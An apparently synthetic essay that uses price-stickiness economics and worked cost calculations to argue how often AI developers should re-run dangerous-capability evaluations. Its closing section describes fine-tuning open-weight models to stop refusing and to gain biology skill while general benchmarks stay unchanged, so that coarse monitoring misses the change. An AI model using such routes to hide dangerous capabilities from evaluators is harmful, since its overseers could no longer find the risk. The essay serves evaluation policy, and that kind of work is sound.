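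### Evidence from price changes alone

Klenow and Kryvtsov (2008) studied American consumer prices from 1988 to 2004, a longer run of the records that Golosov and Lucas used. A price typically lasted about four months, or about seven excluding temporary sales. Changes averaged around 10 percent, although inflation was low.

Some of Klenow and Kryvtsov's findings contradict the time-based models. In Taylor's model, all of a product's prices last equally long, but in the records the time between changes varied widely even for a single product. Calvo's model allows for this variation and correctly predicts that an old price is no more likely to change than a new one, which Klenow and Kryvtsov found after accounting for differences between products. But both models imply that older prices need larger corrections, because costs have had longer to move. A bakery that last changed its price two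 years ago should usually make a bigger change than one that last changed its price a month ago. In the records, the size of a change was unrelated to the age of the price. A threshold would explain this, since a firm would act at about the same gap however long the gap took to build up.

Menu-cost models fit other facts poorly. Over 40 percent of the price changes were smaller than 5 percent, and a fixed menu cost can't explain so many small changes. The random menu costs of Dotsey and colleagues allow small changes, but in their model a price becomes more likely to change as it ages. Their original version also has no shocks to individual firms, so it can't explain why many firms cut their prices while others raise them. None of the models that Klenow and Kryvtsov examined fitted all the facts. In their review of this research, *State- and time-dependent pricing*, Bunn, Bloom and colleagues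 (2026) note that models combining features of both kinds come closer.

The share of prices changing each month stayed fairly steady because, when inflation rose, more firms raised their prices but fewer cut them. The number of evaluations an AI developer runs under a threshold rule would probably be less steady. Capability gaps rarely shrink, so when progress speeds up and more models reach the threshold, no drop in other evaluations offsets the increase.

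### Measuring the gap directly

Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and During Inflation Surges*, estimated the price gaps of Belgian manufacturers. Their quarterly records run from 1999 to 2023 and cover 80 to 90 percent of the sector. In a 2025 version of the paper, Gagliardone and colleagues explain how they measured the gap:

1. They added up what each firm spent on wages, materials and services, using its tax and social security filings, and divided the total by its output to get a cost per unit.
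2. They built an index of the prices charged by the firm's Belgian and foreign competitors.
3. They estimated the firm's best price by giving half the weight to its own cost and half to its competitors' prices. The weights came from their earlier research.
4. They subtracted the price that the firm had charged in the previous quarter.

Suppose the bakery starts with no gap. Its cost per loaf then rises by 6 percent, and other bakeries raise their prices by 2 percent. Its best price rises by 4 percent, the average of the two, so it has a gap of 4 percent until it changes its price.

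This method can't show what profit margin each firm wants, so Gagliardone and colleagues measured every gap relative to the firm's own average. A firm that had always charged too little would therefore seem to have no gap. A developer has the same problem when it compares a new screening score with an old one, because the comparison can't reveal a skill that both tests missed.

The price data were also noisy because the researchers calculated prices by dividing sales by quantities, which can make a price seem to change when it hasn't. About 30 percent of the measured changes were smaller than 1 percent, compared with 3 to 4 percent in other countries' data. To remove false changes, the researchers ignored small ones until the number of remaining changes matched a monthly survey that asked firms whether they had changed their prices.

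They found that firms with larger gaps were more likely to change their prices. If x is the gap, a simple formula fits the chance of a change in a given quarter quite well:

chance of a price change ≈ a + bx²

Here a is the chance when there is no gap, which they estimated at about 19 percent, and b determines how quickly the chance rises with the gap. If the gap doubles, the added chance quadruples. A menu-cost model can produce this formula if the menu cost varies randomly, because the gain from a price change grows roughly with the square of the gap. But the 19 percent is Calvo-like, because it doesn't depend on the gap.

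Firms were quicker to correct a price that was too low than one that was too high, which the formula doesn't capture. When they changed a price, they closed most of the gap. The change was on average about 83 percent as large as the estimated gap before the pandemic, and 92 percent from 2020 to 2023. Errors in measuring the gap probably account for part of the shortfall.

In the 2026 version, the chance of a price change was nearly constant when gaps were small, as in Calvo's model. When gaps were larger than 20 percent in either direction, the chance rose steeply, and average price changes responded about twice as strongly to the gap as when gaps were small. In the 2025 version, the response was only about a quarter stronger for large gaps, so the size of this effect is still uncertain.

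### Broad and narrow selection

American supermarkets also change prices more often when the gap is large. Karadi, Schoenle and Wursten (2023), in *Price Selection in the Microdata*, used barcode records from 2001 to 2012. They had no data on costs, so they measured the gap by comparing a store's price for an item with the average price of the same item in other stores, after allowing for how expensive the store usually was. The chance of a price change rose roughly linearly with the gap, but it stayed well below 50 percent even for gaps of 50 percent.

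Karadi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the selection effect. Broad selection means that prices with larger gaps are more likely to change. Narrow selection means that the extra price changes after an economy-wide shock come mainly from firms whose gaps were already large.

In their fitted model, a store whose price is 5 percent too low has a 10.6 percent chance of changing it in a given month, and a store whose price is 20 percent too low has a 22.9 percent chance. If every store's best price rises by 1 percent, both chances rise by 0.8 percentage points. A larger gap can therefore make a store more likely to change its price without increasing how much a shock adds to that chance.

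The table divides the immediate effect of a small economy-wide shock on prices into three parts. It compares the supermarket records with a model in which the menu cost is fixed, as in Golosov and Lucas.

| Part of the effect | Supermarket records | Fixed menu cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that would have acted anyway make different-sized changes | 73.4% | 22.7% |
| The balance shifts between price increases and cuts, whatever the size of the gap | 26.5% | About 39% |
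| The additional changes come from firms with unusually large gaps (narrow selection) | 0.2% | About 39% |

Karadi and colleagues also studied the two years after real credit shocks. These shocks changed the balance between price increases and cuts, but they didn't affect prices with large gaps any more than prices with small ones. The result was the same for producer prices.

The Belgian formula seems to contradict this, but the two findings may be compatible. If the chance of a change rises with the square of the gap, a shock should add more changes where gaps are already large, which is narrow selection. However, the Belgian curve becomes steep only for gaps beyond 20 percent in either direction, and about 95 percent of the supermarket gaps were smaller than that. The supermarket records may have too few large gaps to show the steep part.

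Broad selection matters more for evaluations, because a developer wants to test the models that have changed most. Narrow selection matters when something, such as a new scaffold, improves many models at once. Under a fixed threshold, the extra evaluations would go to models that were already near the limit. If staff instead used a gradual rule like the supermarkets', some would go to models with small gaps.

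### How firms describe their own pricing

The Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of British firms run by the Bank of England and two universities, has asked firms since 2023 whether they mostly change prices in response to specific events, such as changes in costs or demand, or at fixed intervals. More than 4,200 firms have answered. Bunn and colleagues found that, on average, 54 percent mostly respond to events and 46 percent use fixed intervals.

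The share of firms responding to events was 44 percent in 2019, but that figure relies on what firms remembered in 2025. The researchers also asked firms to recall their practice in 2023 and compared the answers with what the same firms had said at the time. A quarter of the answers didn't match, so the ten-point rise since 2019 is only approximate. The later figures don't depend on memory, and they moved with inflation. The share was 58 percent in early 2023, when firms' prices were rising fastest, and fell to 50 percent two years later before rising to 54 percent.

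Firms' choices seem to depend on how predictable their costs are. In construction, 76 percent of firms respond to events, while 80 percent of health firms use fixed intervals. Firms for which wages are a large part of costs are more likely to use fixed intervals, perhaps because wages often change only once a year. Firms that are less certain about their future prices are more likely to respond to events, although changing prices only once a year may itself make a firm more certain about them.

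The survey's two answers don't match the economic models exactly. A firm may respond to events without having a particular threshold, or review its prices every January and leave most of them unchanged. Some firms with fixed intervals also changed prices more often than usual when inflation surged. The triggers in Google's and OpenAI's policies are closer to "responding to events" than to a numerical threshold.

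### Why the size of the shock matters

*New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?* (Auclert, Rigato, Rognlie and Straub, 2024) compares how average prices respond to small shocks under the two kinds of rule. It proves that a standard menu-cost model behaves like a mixture of two time-based models, one representing changes in which firms act and the other representing changes in how far they move their prices. In numerical tests, a single Calvo model with a suitably chosen frequency came very close to the mixture.

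This frequency is higher than the rate at which firms actually change their prices. Under Calvo's rule, the immediate effect comes entirely from firms that would have changed their prices anyway. In the supermarket records, those firms account for only 73.4 percent of the effect, so a Calvo model would need about 1.4 times the actual frequency (1 ÷ 0.734) to match the initial response. It would need about 4.4 times the actual frequency (1 ÷ 0.227) to match the model with a fixed menu cost.

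The match breaks down when shocks are large, because firms with thresholds then change their prices more often. *Large Shocks Travel Fast* (Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara, 2024) found that when energy and other costs rose in 2022, firms changed prices much more often than before, and the higher costs reached customers quickly. The paper's model, which was fitted to calmer years and let firms respond to their price gaps, predicted this faster response.

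The Belgian records show the same thing firm by firm. In the second quarter of 2022, manufacturers' costs rose by 6.2 percent, mainly because imported materials and energy became more expensive. The shock pushed many firms into the range where the chance of a price change is high, and 63 percent changed their prices that quarter. Gagliardone and colleagues compare this with an earlier average of 36 percent, although the average for 2000 to 2019 in their summary table is 29 percent. Firms also changed prices somewhat more often than usual when costs fell in the second half of 2023.

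They then fed the measured costs into a menu-cost model and Calvo's model, which gave almost identical results for the period before the pandemic. During the surge, the menu-cost model followed inflation closely, while Calvo's model accounted for only about two-thirds of the rise. The menu-cost model combined the two kinds of rule, since it also gave firms occasional random chances to change prices for free. In simulations with this model, a 20 percent cost shock had about three times the immediate effect on inflation of a 10 percent shock, compared with twice the effect in Calvo's model.

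Bunn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain. They asked 1,864 firms how they would respond to hypothetical cost changes of 5 to 20 percent. They also compared firms' actual cost increases with what the firms had predicted a year earlier, and treated the difference as a shock. The table gives the share of each cost change that firms passed on to customers within a year.

| Cost change | Firms that respond to events | Firms with fixed intervals |
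|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, 5 percent | 44% | 40% |
| Imaginary, 10 to 20 percent | 47% | 36% |
| Real and unexpected, more than 3.5 percentage points | 26% | 9% (not clearly different from zero) |

The two groups' answers to the 5 percent question did not differ significantly. The difference in the second row is highly significant, while the one in the last row is significant only at the 10 percent level. Firms chose their own pricing rules, so other differences between them could explain part of the contrast. In the survey experiment, the contrast remained after the researchers controlled for size, age, productivity and several kinds of cost.

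After oil supply shocks, firms that respond to events made most of their price adjustment within a year. Firms on fixed schedules showed little clear response in that time but caught up after about six quarters.

### What carries over to evaluations

Many firms use schedules, many others respond to events, and the best-fitting models combine the two. This pattern alone doesn't give AI developers a reason to combine them. The British survey is more useful because it suggests that firms choose a rule according to how steady their costs are. AI models change both gradually and suddenly, so developers have some reason to use both kinds of rule.

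The evidence on large shocks supports adding a threshold to a schedule, even if the threshold would seldom matter. In a quiet year, a developer with both might run nearly the same evaluations as one with only a schedule, but the threshold would make a difference after a large fine-tune or a much better scaffold. A developer that looked back over several quiet years could easily conclude that its threshold was useless, just as an economist whose Belgian data ended in 2019 would have seen little wrong with Calvo's model.

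The near-equivalence for small shocks does not show that a fixed schedule is good enough for AI evaluations. Auclert and colleagues studied the average price across many firms, where one firm's early price change can make up for another's late one. But testing one AI model early does not make up for testing another late if the second has a dangerous skill.

Suppose a developer has ten models, each with a capability gap of 4 on some scale. A second developer also has ten models, but nine have no gap and the tenth, after a large fine-tune, has a gap of 40. The average gap is 4 in both cases. If expected harm grows with the square of the gap, the first developer's total is 10 × 4² = 160, and the second's is 40² = 1,600. If the second developer tests every six months and the fine-tune came just after a test, it could go almost six months without finding the gap.

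The British firms with fixed intervals eventually caught up with the others, so for a study of inflation, the choice of rule affects the timing of price changes more than their eventual size. Catching up later is less reassuring for a developer, because someone could use the dangerous capability before the next scheduled test finds it.

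## Which rule costs less: a calculation

A developer's savings from using a threshold depend on how the capability gap grows, how much harm a gap does and what a full evaluation costs. No one has measured the harm from a given gap in dangerous capabilities, so any worked example must use invented numbers. The calculation can still show how large the savings could be and which assumptions they depend on.

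The simplest version borrows the firm's problem and makes four assumptions:

- The gap, x, wanders at random and is as likely to fall as to rise. Its variance grows by s² each month, so t months after an evaluation the average of x² is s²t.
- Harm accrues at a rate of B·x² per month, where B converts the gap into money.
- A full evaluation costs K and returns the gap to zero, because the recorded result then matches the model.
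- The developer can see the size of the gap at any time for free.

The least realistic assumption is that the developer can observe for free the gap between a model's current capabilities and its last evaluation. This favors the threshold rule, because a fixed schedule doesn't use that information. The squared loss also treats overestimating a model's capabilities as being as bad as underestimating them, which is more reasonable for a bakery setting prices than for an AI developer.

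### Three rules and a coin

Suppose the gap moves by one unit each month, up if a coin lands heads and down if it lands tails. Three developers each run one full evaluation every nine months on average. The first evaluates on a fixed schedule, the second when the gap reaches a threshold, and the third on random dates.

The developer with the calendar tests every nine months. Each toss changes a gap of x to x + 1 or x − 1, and the squares of those average x² + 1, so each toss adds 1 to the average squared gap. That average is 0 in the first month after a test and rises by 1 each month to 8 in the ninth. The mean over the nine months is 36 ÷ 9 = 4.

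The developer with the threshold tests as soon as the gap reaches 3 in either direction. Ignoring the sign, the gap at the start of a month can be 0, 1 or 2. From 0 it moves to 1. From 1 it is equally likely to move to 0 or 2. From 2 it is equally likely to move to 1 or 3, and at 3 the developer tests and the gap returns to 0. In the long run, out of every nine months, three start with a gap of 0, four with a gap of 1 and two with a gap of 2. (As a check, half of the four months at 1 should lead to a month at 2, which gives two.) Half of the months at 2 end in a test, so the developer tests once every nine months on average. The mean squared gap is (3 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 4) ÷ 9 = 1⅓.

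The developer with random test dates has a one-in-nine chance of testing each month. Because some waits are very long, its latest result is eight months old on average, compared with four months under the fixed schedule. The mean squared gap is therefore 8.

All three developers run the same number of tests, but their mean squared gaps are 1⅓, 4 and 8, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 6.

### The same ratio for any interval

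The ratio doesn't depend on the coin or the nine months. If the gap moves in very small steps of size d, then (x + d)⁴ and (x − d)⁴ average x⁴ + 6x²d² + d⁴, and the last term is too small to matter. So x⁴ grows on average by 6s²x² per month. Since the gap starts from zero after each test, the average of x⁴ at the next test equals 6s² times all the squared gap that has built up in between. If T is the average number of months between tests, then:

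mean squared gap = (average of x⁴ at a test) ÷ (6s²T)

The average of x² at a test is s²T under all three rules. The rules differ in the average of x⁴, which is higher when the gap is very large at a few tests. Kurtosis, the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², measures this. The mean squared gap is s²T × kurtosis ÷ 6.

| Rule | Gaps that the tests find | Kurtosis | Mean squared gap |
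|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | All the same size | 1 | s²T/6 |
| Clock | Bell-shaped, many near zero | 3 | s²T/2 |
| Random dates | Many tiny, a few very large | 6 | s²T |

Economists reached the same three numbers while studying how monetary shocks affect output. In *The Real Effects of Monetary Shocks in Sticky Price Models*, Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi (2016) prove that the total effect of a small shock on output is proportional to the kurtosis of price changes divided by their frequency. The working version, *Small and Large Price Changes and the Propagation of Monetary Shocks* (2014), gives a kurtosis of 1 for the Golosov-Lucas model, 3 for Taylor's and 6 for Calvo's. If firms change prices equally often in all three, the total effect is six times as large in Calvo's model as in Golosov and Lucas's.

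That result is about output, but *Inflation and misallocation in New Keynesian models* (Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the losses from wrong prices, which are proportional to the mean squared price gap. For the same frequency and average size of price changes, these losses are twice as large in Calvo's model as in Taylor's, and six times as large as in the menu-cost model.

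Real firms fall between these models. After correcting for measurement error and differences between products, Alvarez and colleagues estimate in the working version of their paper that the kurtosis of price changes is about 4 in the United States and 5 in France. Cavallo and colleagues find values between 2.1 and 2.7 for food and drink in most of the euro-area countries they studied. If the US figure applied to evaluations, the mean squared gap would be four times that under a strict threshold with the same number of tests.

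*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two rules in an engineering setting, where a controller is meant to keep a randomly wandering quantity near zero. The controller can correct the quantity at regular intervals or whenever the quantity has moved a set distance. With the same number of corrections, regular intervals produce three times the mean squared error, as in the table. The paper's headline figure is 4.7 because it compares the threshold with a conventional controller that spreads each correction over the whole interval. An evaluation corrects the record all at once, so 3 is the relevant figure here.

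A threshold is also the best possible rule in this setting. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) studies how a distant observer can best track a randomly wandering signal from a limited number of samples, and proves that no rule using only past and present information does better than a threshold. If the sampler can't use the signal's value to decide when to sample, the best it can do is manage the age of its latest sample. A calendar is therefore a sensible choice for a developer that knows nothing about the gap until it runs the next test.

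### The best interval and the best threshold

A developer that tests less often pays for fewer evaluations but accepts larger gaps. Its total cost per month is:

cBs²T + K/T

where c is 1/6 for a threshold, 1/2 for a clock and 1 for random dates. The two terms always multiply to the same number, cBs²K, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. At the best interval, then, the developer spends as much on testing as it loses through harm. Solving for T gives:

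- Clock: test every √(2K/(Bs²)) months.
- Random dates: test every √(K/(Bs²)) months on average.
- Threshold: test when the gap reaches (6Ks²/B)^(1/4) in either direction.

In the working version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues give the same threshold formula for a firm and credit it to Robert Barro and Avinash Dixit. The formula is approximate for a firm because the firm gives less weight to later losses, but it is accurate when the menu cost is small. It is exact for a developer that weighs all months equally.

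Let K = 18, B = 1 and s² = 1. The table shows the best version of each rule.

| Rule | Average months between tests | Harm per month | Testing cost per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3.2 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Clock | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Random dates | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

The developer using a threshold runs a little over half as many tests as the one using a fixed schedule, and suffers a little over half as much harm. The totals are closer together than 1 to 3 to 6 because a developer with a worse rule can partly make up for it by testing more often.

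The fixed schedule costs about 2.5 a month more than the threshold rule, or 14 percent of the price of a full evaluation. That is the most a developer should pay each month to observe the gap that the threshold rule depends on. A real screening test would be worth less because it would miss some changes.

### What B would mean in practice

B is hard to interpret on its own, but we can use the formulas to work out what value a developer's schedule implies. At the best clock interval, the expected harm between two tests equals the cost of one test. Suppose a full evaluation costs $500,000, which is a rough guess, and a developer tests every six months. If that is the best interval, an out-of-date result must cause an expected $500,000 of harm over those six months. If the harm is an attack that would cost the world $10 billion, the out-of-date result must raise the chance of an attack in that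 time by 1 in 20,000. A developer that thinks the added chance is higher should test more often, provided that it counts all the harm and not only its own share.

No one can estimate such a small probability well, so it matters how much an error in B would raise the total cost. Suppose the true value of B in the example is 4, but the developer thinks it is 1 and keeps the threshold of 3.2. The total cost is then 8.7 a month, compared with 6.9 at the correct threshold of about 2.3. Underestimating the harm by a factor of four therefore raises the cost by only 25 percent. The best possible fixed schedule would cost 12.0 a month.

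An error in B changes the threshold only slightly because the formula takes a fourth root. B would have to be wrong by a factor of almost ten before the badly set threshold had as high a total cost as a fixed schedule with the best possible interval. This comparison assumes that the developer can see the gap. A large error in B could also do much more damage in absolute terms when the harm is a catastrophe rather than lost profit.

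### Steady growth

Capability gaps rarely shrink, so suppose instead that the gap grows by exactly 1 unit a month. Re-running the evaluations every three months is then the same as re-running them whenever the gap reaches 3 units.

The squared gap averages T²/3 over an interval of T months. With K = 18, the total monthly cost is T²/3 + 18/T, which is lowest at T = 3. At that interval, the developer loses 3 a month through harm and spends 6 on testing, for a total of 9. Testing at random dates is still much worse, at 16.4 a month, because an occasional long wait lets a very large gap build up.

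If growth were this regular, the developer could do better than either rule. It could raise the recorded capability by 1 each month and stop testing, since it would learn nothing new from an evaluation. The developer needs evaluations to measure the part of the change it can't predict.

The threshold rule has a smaller advantage over the fixed schedule when the gap both grows and wanders than when it only wanders. The table gives each rule's lowest total cost per month, with K = 18 and B = 1. The variance is 1 per month in every row except the one without randomness.

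| How the gap moves | Threshold | Clock | Random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders at random | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Wanders and grows by 0.5 a month | 5.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Grows by exactly 1 a month | 9.0 | 9.0 | 16.4 |
| Jumps by 5, up or down, every 25 months on average | 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

If the developer in the second row correctly forecasts the steady growth and adds it to its records, its figures become those in the first row. The forecast saves 1.8 a month with a clock and 1.5 with a threshold.

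Growth can also reinforce itself, for example if each new elicitation technique makes the next one easier to find. Åström and Bernhardsson studied systems like this, in which deviations tend to widen by themselves. The threshold's advantage over regular intervals was larger in these systems than in ones that simply wander, especially when corrections were far apart. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) also found that the threshold did better in a class of systems with two linked variables.

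### Rare, large jumps

A large fine-tune or a much better scaffold can open a gap all at once. In the last row of the table, the gap stays still for 25 months on average and then jumps by 5. The variance per month is 5² ÷ 25 = 1, the same as in the first row, so the costs of the clock and random dates don't change, and the best interval for the clock is still six months. After a jump, the developer waits three months on average for the next test, while harm accrues at 25 a month. Each jump therefore causes 75 of harm, which a test costing 18 would have prevented if run right after the jump.

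With any threshold below 5, the developer tests immediately after each jump and at no other time. This costs 18 every 25 months, or 0.72 a month. The fixed schedule now costs more than eight times as much as the threshold rule, compared with 1.7 times when the gap wandered.

The dates of these tests would look random to an outsider, with the same 4 percent chance in every month, as in Calvo's model. But a developer that chose its dates at random, with the same average interval of 25 months, would suffer harm of 25 a month. The threshold leads to less harm because each test comes just after a change.

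This helps explain why menu-cost and Calvo models can produce almost the same inflation after small shocks and still differ greatly in cost. In Gertler and Leahy's menu-cost model, shocks are rare and vary widely in size, and Rognlie shows that the model's average price responds to small shocks exactly as in a Calvo model. Auclert, Rigato and colleagues (2022) state in the working version of *New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?* that their broader result does not address how much the two kinds of pricing cost society.

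### Slow tests and extra tests

Full evaluations take weeks, and the result describes the model as it was when the evaluation began. If every evaluation takes one month, the record is always a month further behind, which adds s² to the mean squared gap under all three rules. In the example, each total rises by 1, to 4.5 for the threshold, 7.0 for the clock and 9.5 for random dates. The delay doesn't change the order of the rules or their best settings.

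Sun and colleagues examine a harder case, in which delays vary and only one sample can be in transit at a time. They prove that the sampler should ignore the threshold until the previous sample has arrived. If the signal has already moved far enough by then, the sampler should sample again at once, and otherwise it should wait. Waiting is best even when there is no limit on the number of samples. An evaluation team that can handle only one model version at a time has a similar reason to wait. If it always started a new test as soon as it finished the last, it would often be busy testing an almost unchanged model when a large change came along.

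A developer with a threshold will probably also run some tests for unrelated reasons, such as an outside tester becoming available. The online appendix to *The real effects of monetary shocks in sticky price models* gives a formula for the kurtosis when a firm has both a threshold and random chances to change its price for free. If half of all changes come from each, the kurtosis is about 1.6. For a developer that pays for every test, the best mixed rule of this kind would cost 4.4 a month in the example, compared with 3.5 for a pure threshold and 6.0 for a fixed schedule. A threshold is therefore useful even if it triggers only half of the tests.

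### When harm begins at a danger level

The squared loss is reasonable for a bakery, but a gap in dangerous capabilities may do no harm until the model can give serious help with an attack. Suppose two models both have a gap of 3, so the squared loss is 9 for each. One has a safety buffer of 10 and is still far from dangerous, while the other has a buffer of 2 and is already past the danger level.

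If harm begins only at a danger level, the developer needs to know how likely the gap is to pass the buffer before the next test. Suppose the gap wanders with s² = 1 and the developer adjusts its safeguards after each evaluation to restore the full buffer. On a fixed schedule, the chance that the gap passes the buffer at some point is twice the chance that it is above the buffer at the end of the interval, because a gap that reaches the buffer is equally likely to finish above or below it. If evaluations fall on random dates, an average of T months apart, the chance of passing a buffer of b is exp(−b√(2/(s²T))).

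| Buffer | Chance of passing it before the next test, six-month clock | Same chance, random dates averaging six months | Average interval with a threshold at the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 32% | 4 months |
| 5 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 25 months |
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.3% | 100 months |

With a buffer of 10, the chance of missing a dangerous model is about 70 times as high with random dates as with a fixed schedule, because most of the risk comes from the few very long intervals. With a buffer of 2, random dates have the lower chance per interval, since many of their intervals are short. But a developer facing a 32 percent chance of missing a dangerous model needs a different plan, however it chooses the dates.

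The best threshold now depends on the model's buffer. The threshold of 3.2, which was best under the squared loss, is too high for a model with a buffer of 2, because the model would become dangerous before the developer tested it. For a model with a buffer of 5, it leads to a test every 10.4 months when one every 25 months would be enough. A single threshold for all models, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute, will therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

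A threshold set at the buffer would leave no time to run the evaluation. Suppose the buffer is 5, a test takes one month and the developer accepts a 1 percent chance that the model becomes dangerous before the result arrives. The gap has a 1 percent chance of rising by 2.6 or more in a month, so the threshold should be 5 − 2.6 = 2.4. The developer would then test every 5.9 months on average and spend 3.1 a month on testing. On a fixed schedule, it would have to test every 2.8 months and spend 6.5 a month to limit the chance to 1 percent for each interval. The threshold costs less than half as much, and the developer could save more by skipping tests when the gap has fallen.

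Jumps are a more serious problem here than under the squared loss. If one fine-tune raises the gap by 6 and the buffer is 5, the model passes the danger level, and even a developer that sees the jump immediately can only test a model that is already dangerous. The developer can avoid this by evaluating the fine-tuned version before releasing it, as the EU's code requires for deliberate changes that seriously weaken the case for accepting a model's risks. It can't do this when the jump comes from someone else's scaffold.

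## When a change in capability cannot be seen without testing

A developer learns the size of the capability gap mainly by running a full evaluation, so it has to base any threshold on something easier to measure, such as a benchmark score or the amount of training since the last evaluation.

Finding out whether a price is wrong can cost a firm more than changing it. Woodford notes that at one closely studied firm, managers' work on reviewing prices cost seven times as much as physically changing them. Most threshold models assume that firms can see how wrong their prices are for free, but Woodford and other economists have built models in which firms must pay to find out.

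### Paying to look

*Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2006) models a producer that must pay to acquire and process information, so it updates its plans only occasionally and ignores the news in between. In the basic version, it updates at equal intervals, because it learns nothing between updates and can base the next one only on the age of its information. The producer chooses this schedule, whereas Taylor assumed a fixed one. In the worked example, where a full evaluation costs 18 and the variance of the gap grows by 1 a month, the best interval is six months.

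Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, gave the firm two separate costs. The bakery might pay an accountant to work out the best price for a loaf, and then decide whether the gap is worth the cost of new labels. If only the accountant costs money, the bakery reviews and changes its price at equal intervals, as in Reis's model. If only the labels cost money, it watches the gap constantly and acts at a threshold. With both costs, it does the following:

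1. It pays for a review and learns the gap, x.
2. If the gap is outside the band of inaction, it changes the price and waits τ̂ months before the next review.
3. If the gap is inside the band, it keeps the price and waits only τ̂ − x²/s² months, where s² is the monthly growth in the gap's variance.

The formula in step 3 schedules each review for when the expected squared gap reaches a set level. Suppose s² is 1 and τ̂ is 4. After a price change, the expected squared gap starts at 0 and reaches 4 in four months. If a review finds a gap of 1, the squared gap starts at 1 and is expected to reach 4 in three months. If the review finds a gap of 1.5, the bakery's next review is due after 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 months.

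A screening test corresponds to the accountant's review, and a full evaluation corresponds to the new labels. An AI developer that finds a model close to the threshold should therefore screen it again sooner than it would a model that has barely changed. The exact formula may not apply, because Alvarez and colleagues derived it for small menu costs, and a full evaluation probably costs far more than a screening test.

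Real firms also review their prices more often than they change them. The median firm in the euro area reviews its main price 2.7 times a year and changes it once, while the median firm in Canada reviews 12 times and changes 4 times. Alvarez and colleagues consider these figures imprecise, partly because many surveys offered only coarse choices such as "quarterly" or "yearly", and they put the most accurate estimates at one to two reviews per change. A developer should probably run many more screening tests than that per full evaluation. In Alvarez and colleagues' model, the best ratio depends only on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a price change, and an automated screening test can cost only a few hundred dollars.

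The cost of testing may also vary over time. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2014), in *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers*, found that firms review their prices at almost equal intervals when changes in the cost of a review are brief, but vary the interval when a high or low cost tends to last. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't change its testing schedule because virologists are scarce this week, but it might save money by waiting longer between tests if the shortage will last a year.

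### Acting on a rough idea of the gap

Firms in Woodford's model get a rough signal each month and use it to decide whether to pay for a full review. A developer with a screening test that is only partly reliable is in a similar position. A more precise signal costs more. The model gives a strict threshold when information is free and Calvo's rule when its cost is unlimited. Between these extremes, a larger gap makes a review more likely, but some firms review prices that are exactly right.

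Woodford set the cost of information so that his model matched the size and frequency of real price changes. In the model, 18.4 percent of firms change their prices each month. After a small monetary shock, the average price moves by 22.0 percent of the shock in the first month, compared with 18.4 percent in a Calvo model with the same frequency of price changes. Prices are only about 20 percent more flexible than under Calvo's rule. With free information they are about 4.5 times as flexible, so costly information removes most of the threshold's effect.

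These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Woodford's firms respond to the monetary shock with rules designed for shocks to their own business. They also spend about 9 percent of the value of their output on price reviews, roughly one and a half times what the closely studied firm spent in total on changing prices. In *Logit price dynamics*, Costain and Nakov (2018) found a larger role for thresholds. Their firms have all the information they need but make mistakes because careful decisions take time. The effects of monetary shocks in their model are about halfway between those in the menu-cost and Calvo models.

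Even with a useless screening test, a developer can re-run its evaluations on a fixed schedule, because it has a calendar. Woodford's firms end up with Calvo's random timing because keeping track of time is also costly for them, an assumption that Alvarez and colleagues call extreme.

A model may gain a dangerous skill in virology without any visible effect on sales or ordinary use. Its developer therefore can't count on noticing a large change without testing, although Woodford expects even inattentive firms to notice a very large shock. In his model, firms are quicker to review a price that may be too low than one that may be too high, because underpricing loses them more money. A developer should likewise set its screening threshold low, since a missed change is worse than an unnecessary evaluation.

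### Effective compute and general benchmarks

Effective compute is a convenient substitute for the gap when a developer trains a new model, but it doesn't reflect what the model has learned about a particular field. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same design and size on 550 billion tokens each, but first removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The filtered models had similar general abilities to the unfiltered one but knew much less about the biology that researchers use as a proxy for weapons knowledge. On one version of the test of that biology, they scored no better than chance. Comparing the models by compute, even after adjusting for general performance, would have shown almost no difference.

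The models were small, and filtering removed most of the relevant text. A milder change in the data may matter much less. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights, with the company's o4-mini, which scored similarly on general tests. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, but once the researchers had trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology tests. General scores would have been a good guide here, and they seem most reliable when developers have trained the models being compared on broadly similar data.

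Fine-tuning a model on biology deliberately changes its training data. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on specialist tasks, with a web browser, to make it as capable as possible of helping with biological threats. They expected targeted gains but no dramatic change in general ability, because the model had already had extensive general training. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one that requires long written answers, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outperformed human experts.

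This gain came partly from fewer refusals and partly from greater skill. The researchers also trained a version only to stop refusing. It almost never refused unsafe requests, yet kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A developer watching only those benchmarks would have missed a change that made the model much more useful to an attacker.

*Bioalignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern after fine-tuning on biology texts. The models became more favorable toward biological systems, but their scores on five general benchmarks stayed within 2.5 percent of earlier levels. For one small model, 544 training examples were enough for a measurable shift. The researchers measured the models' leanings, not their skill, so this is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities than the gpt-oss experiment.

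### Screening tests in the dangerous field

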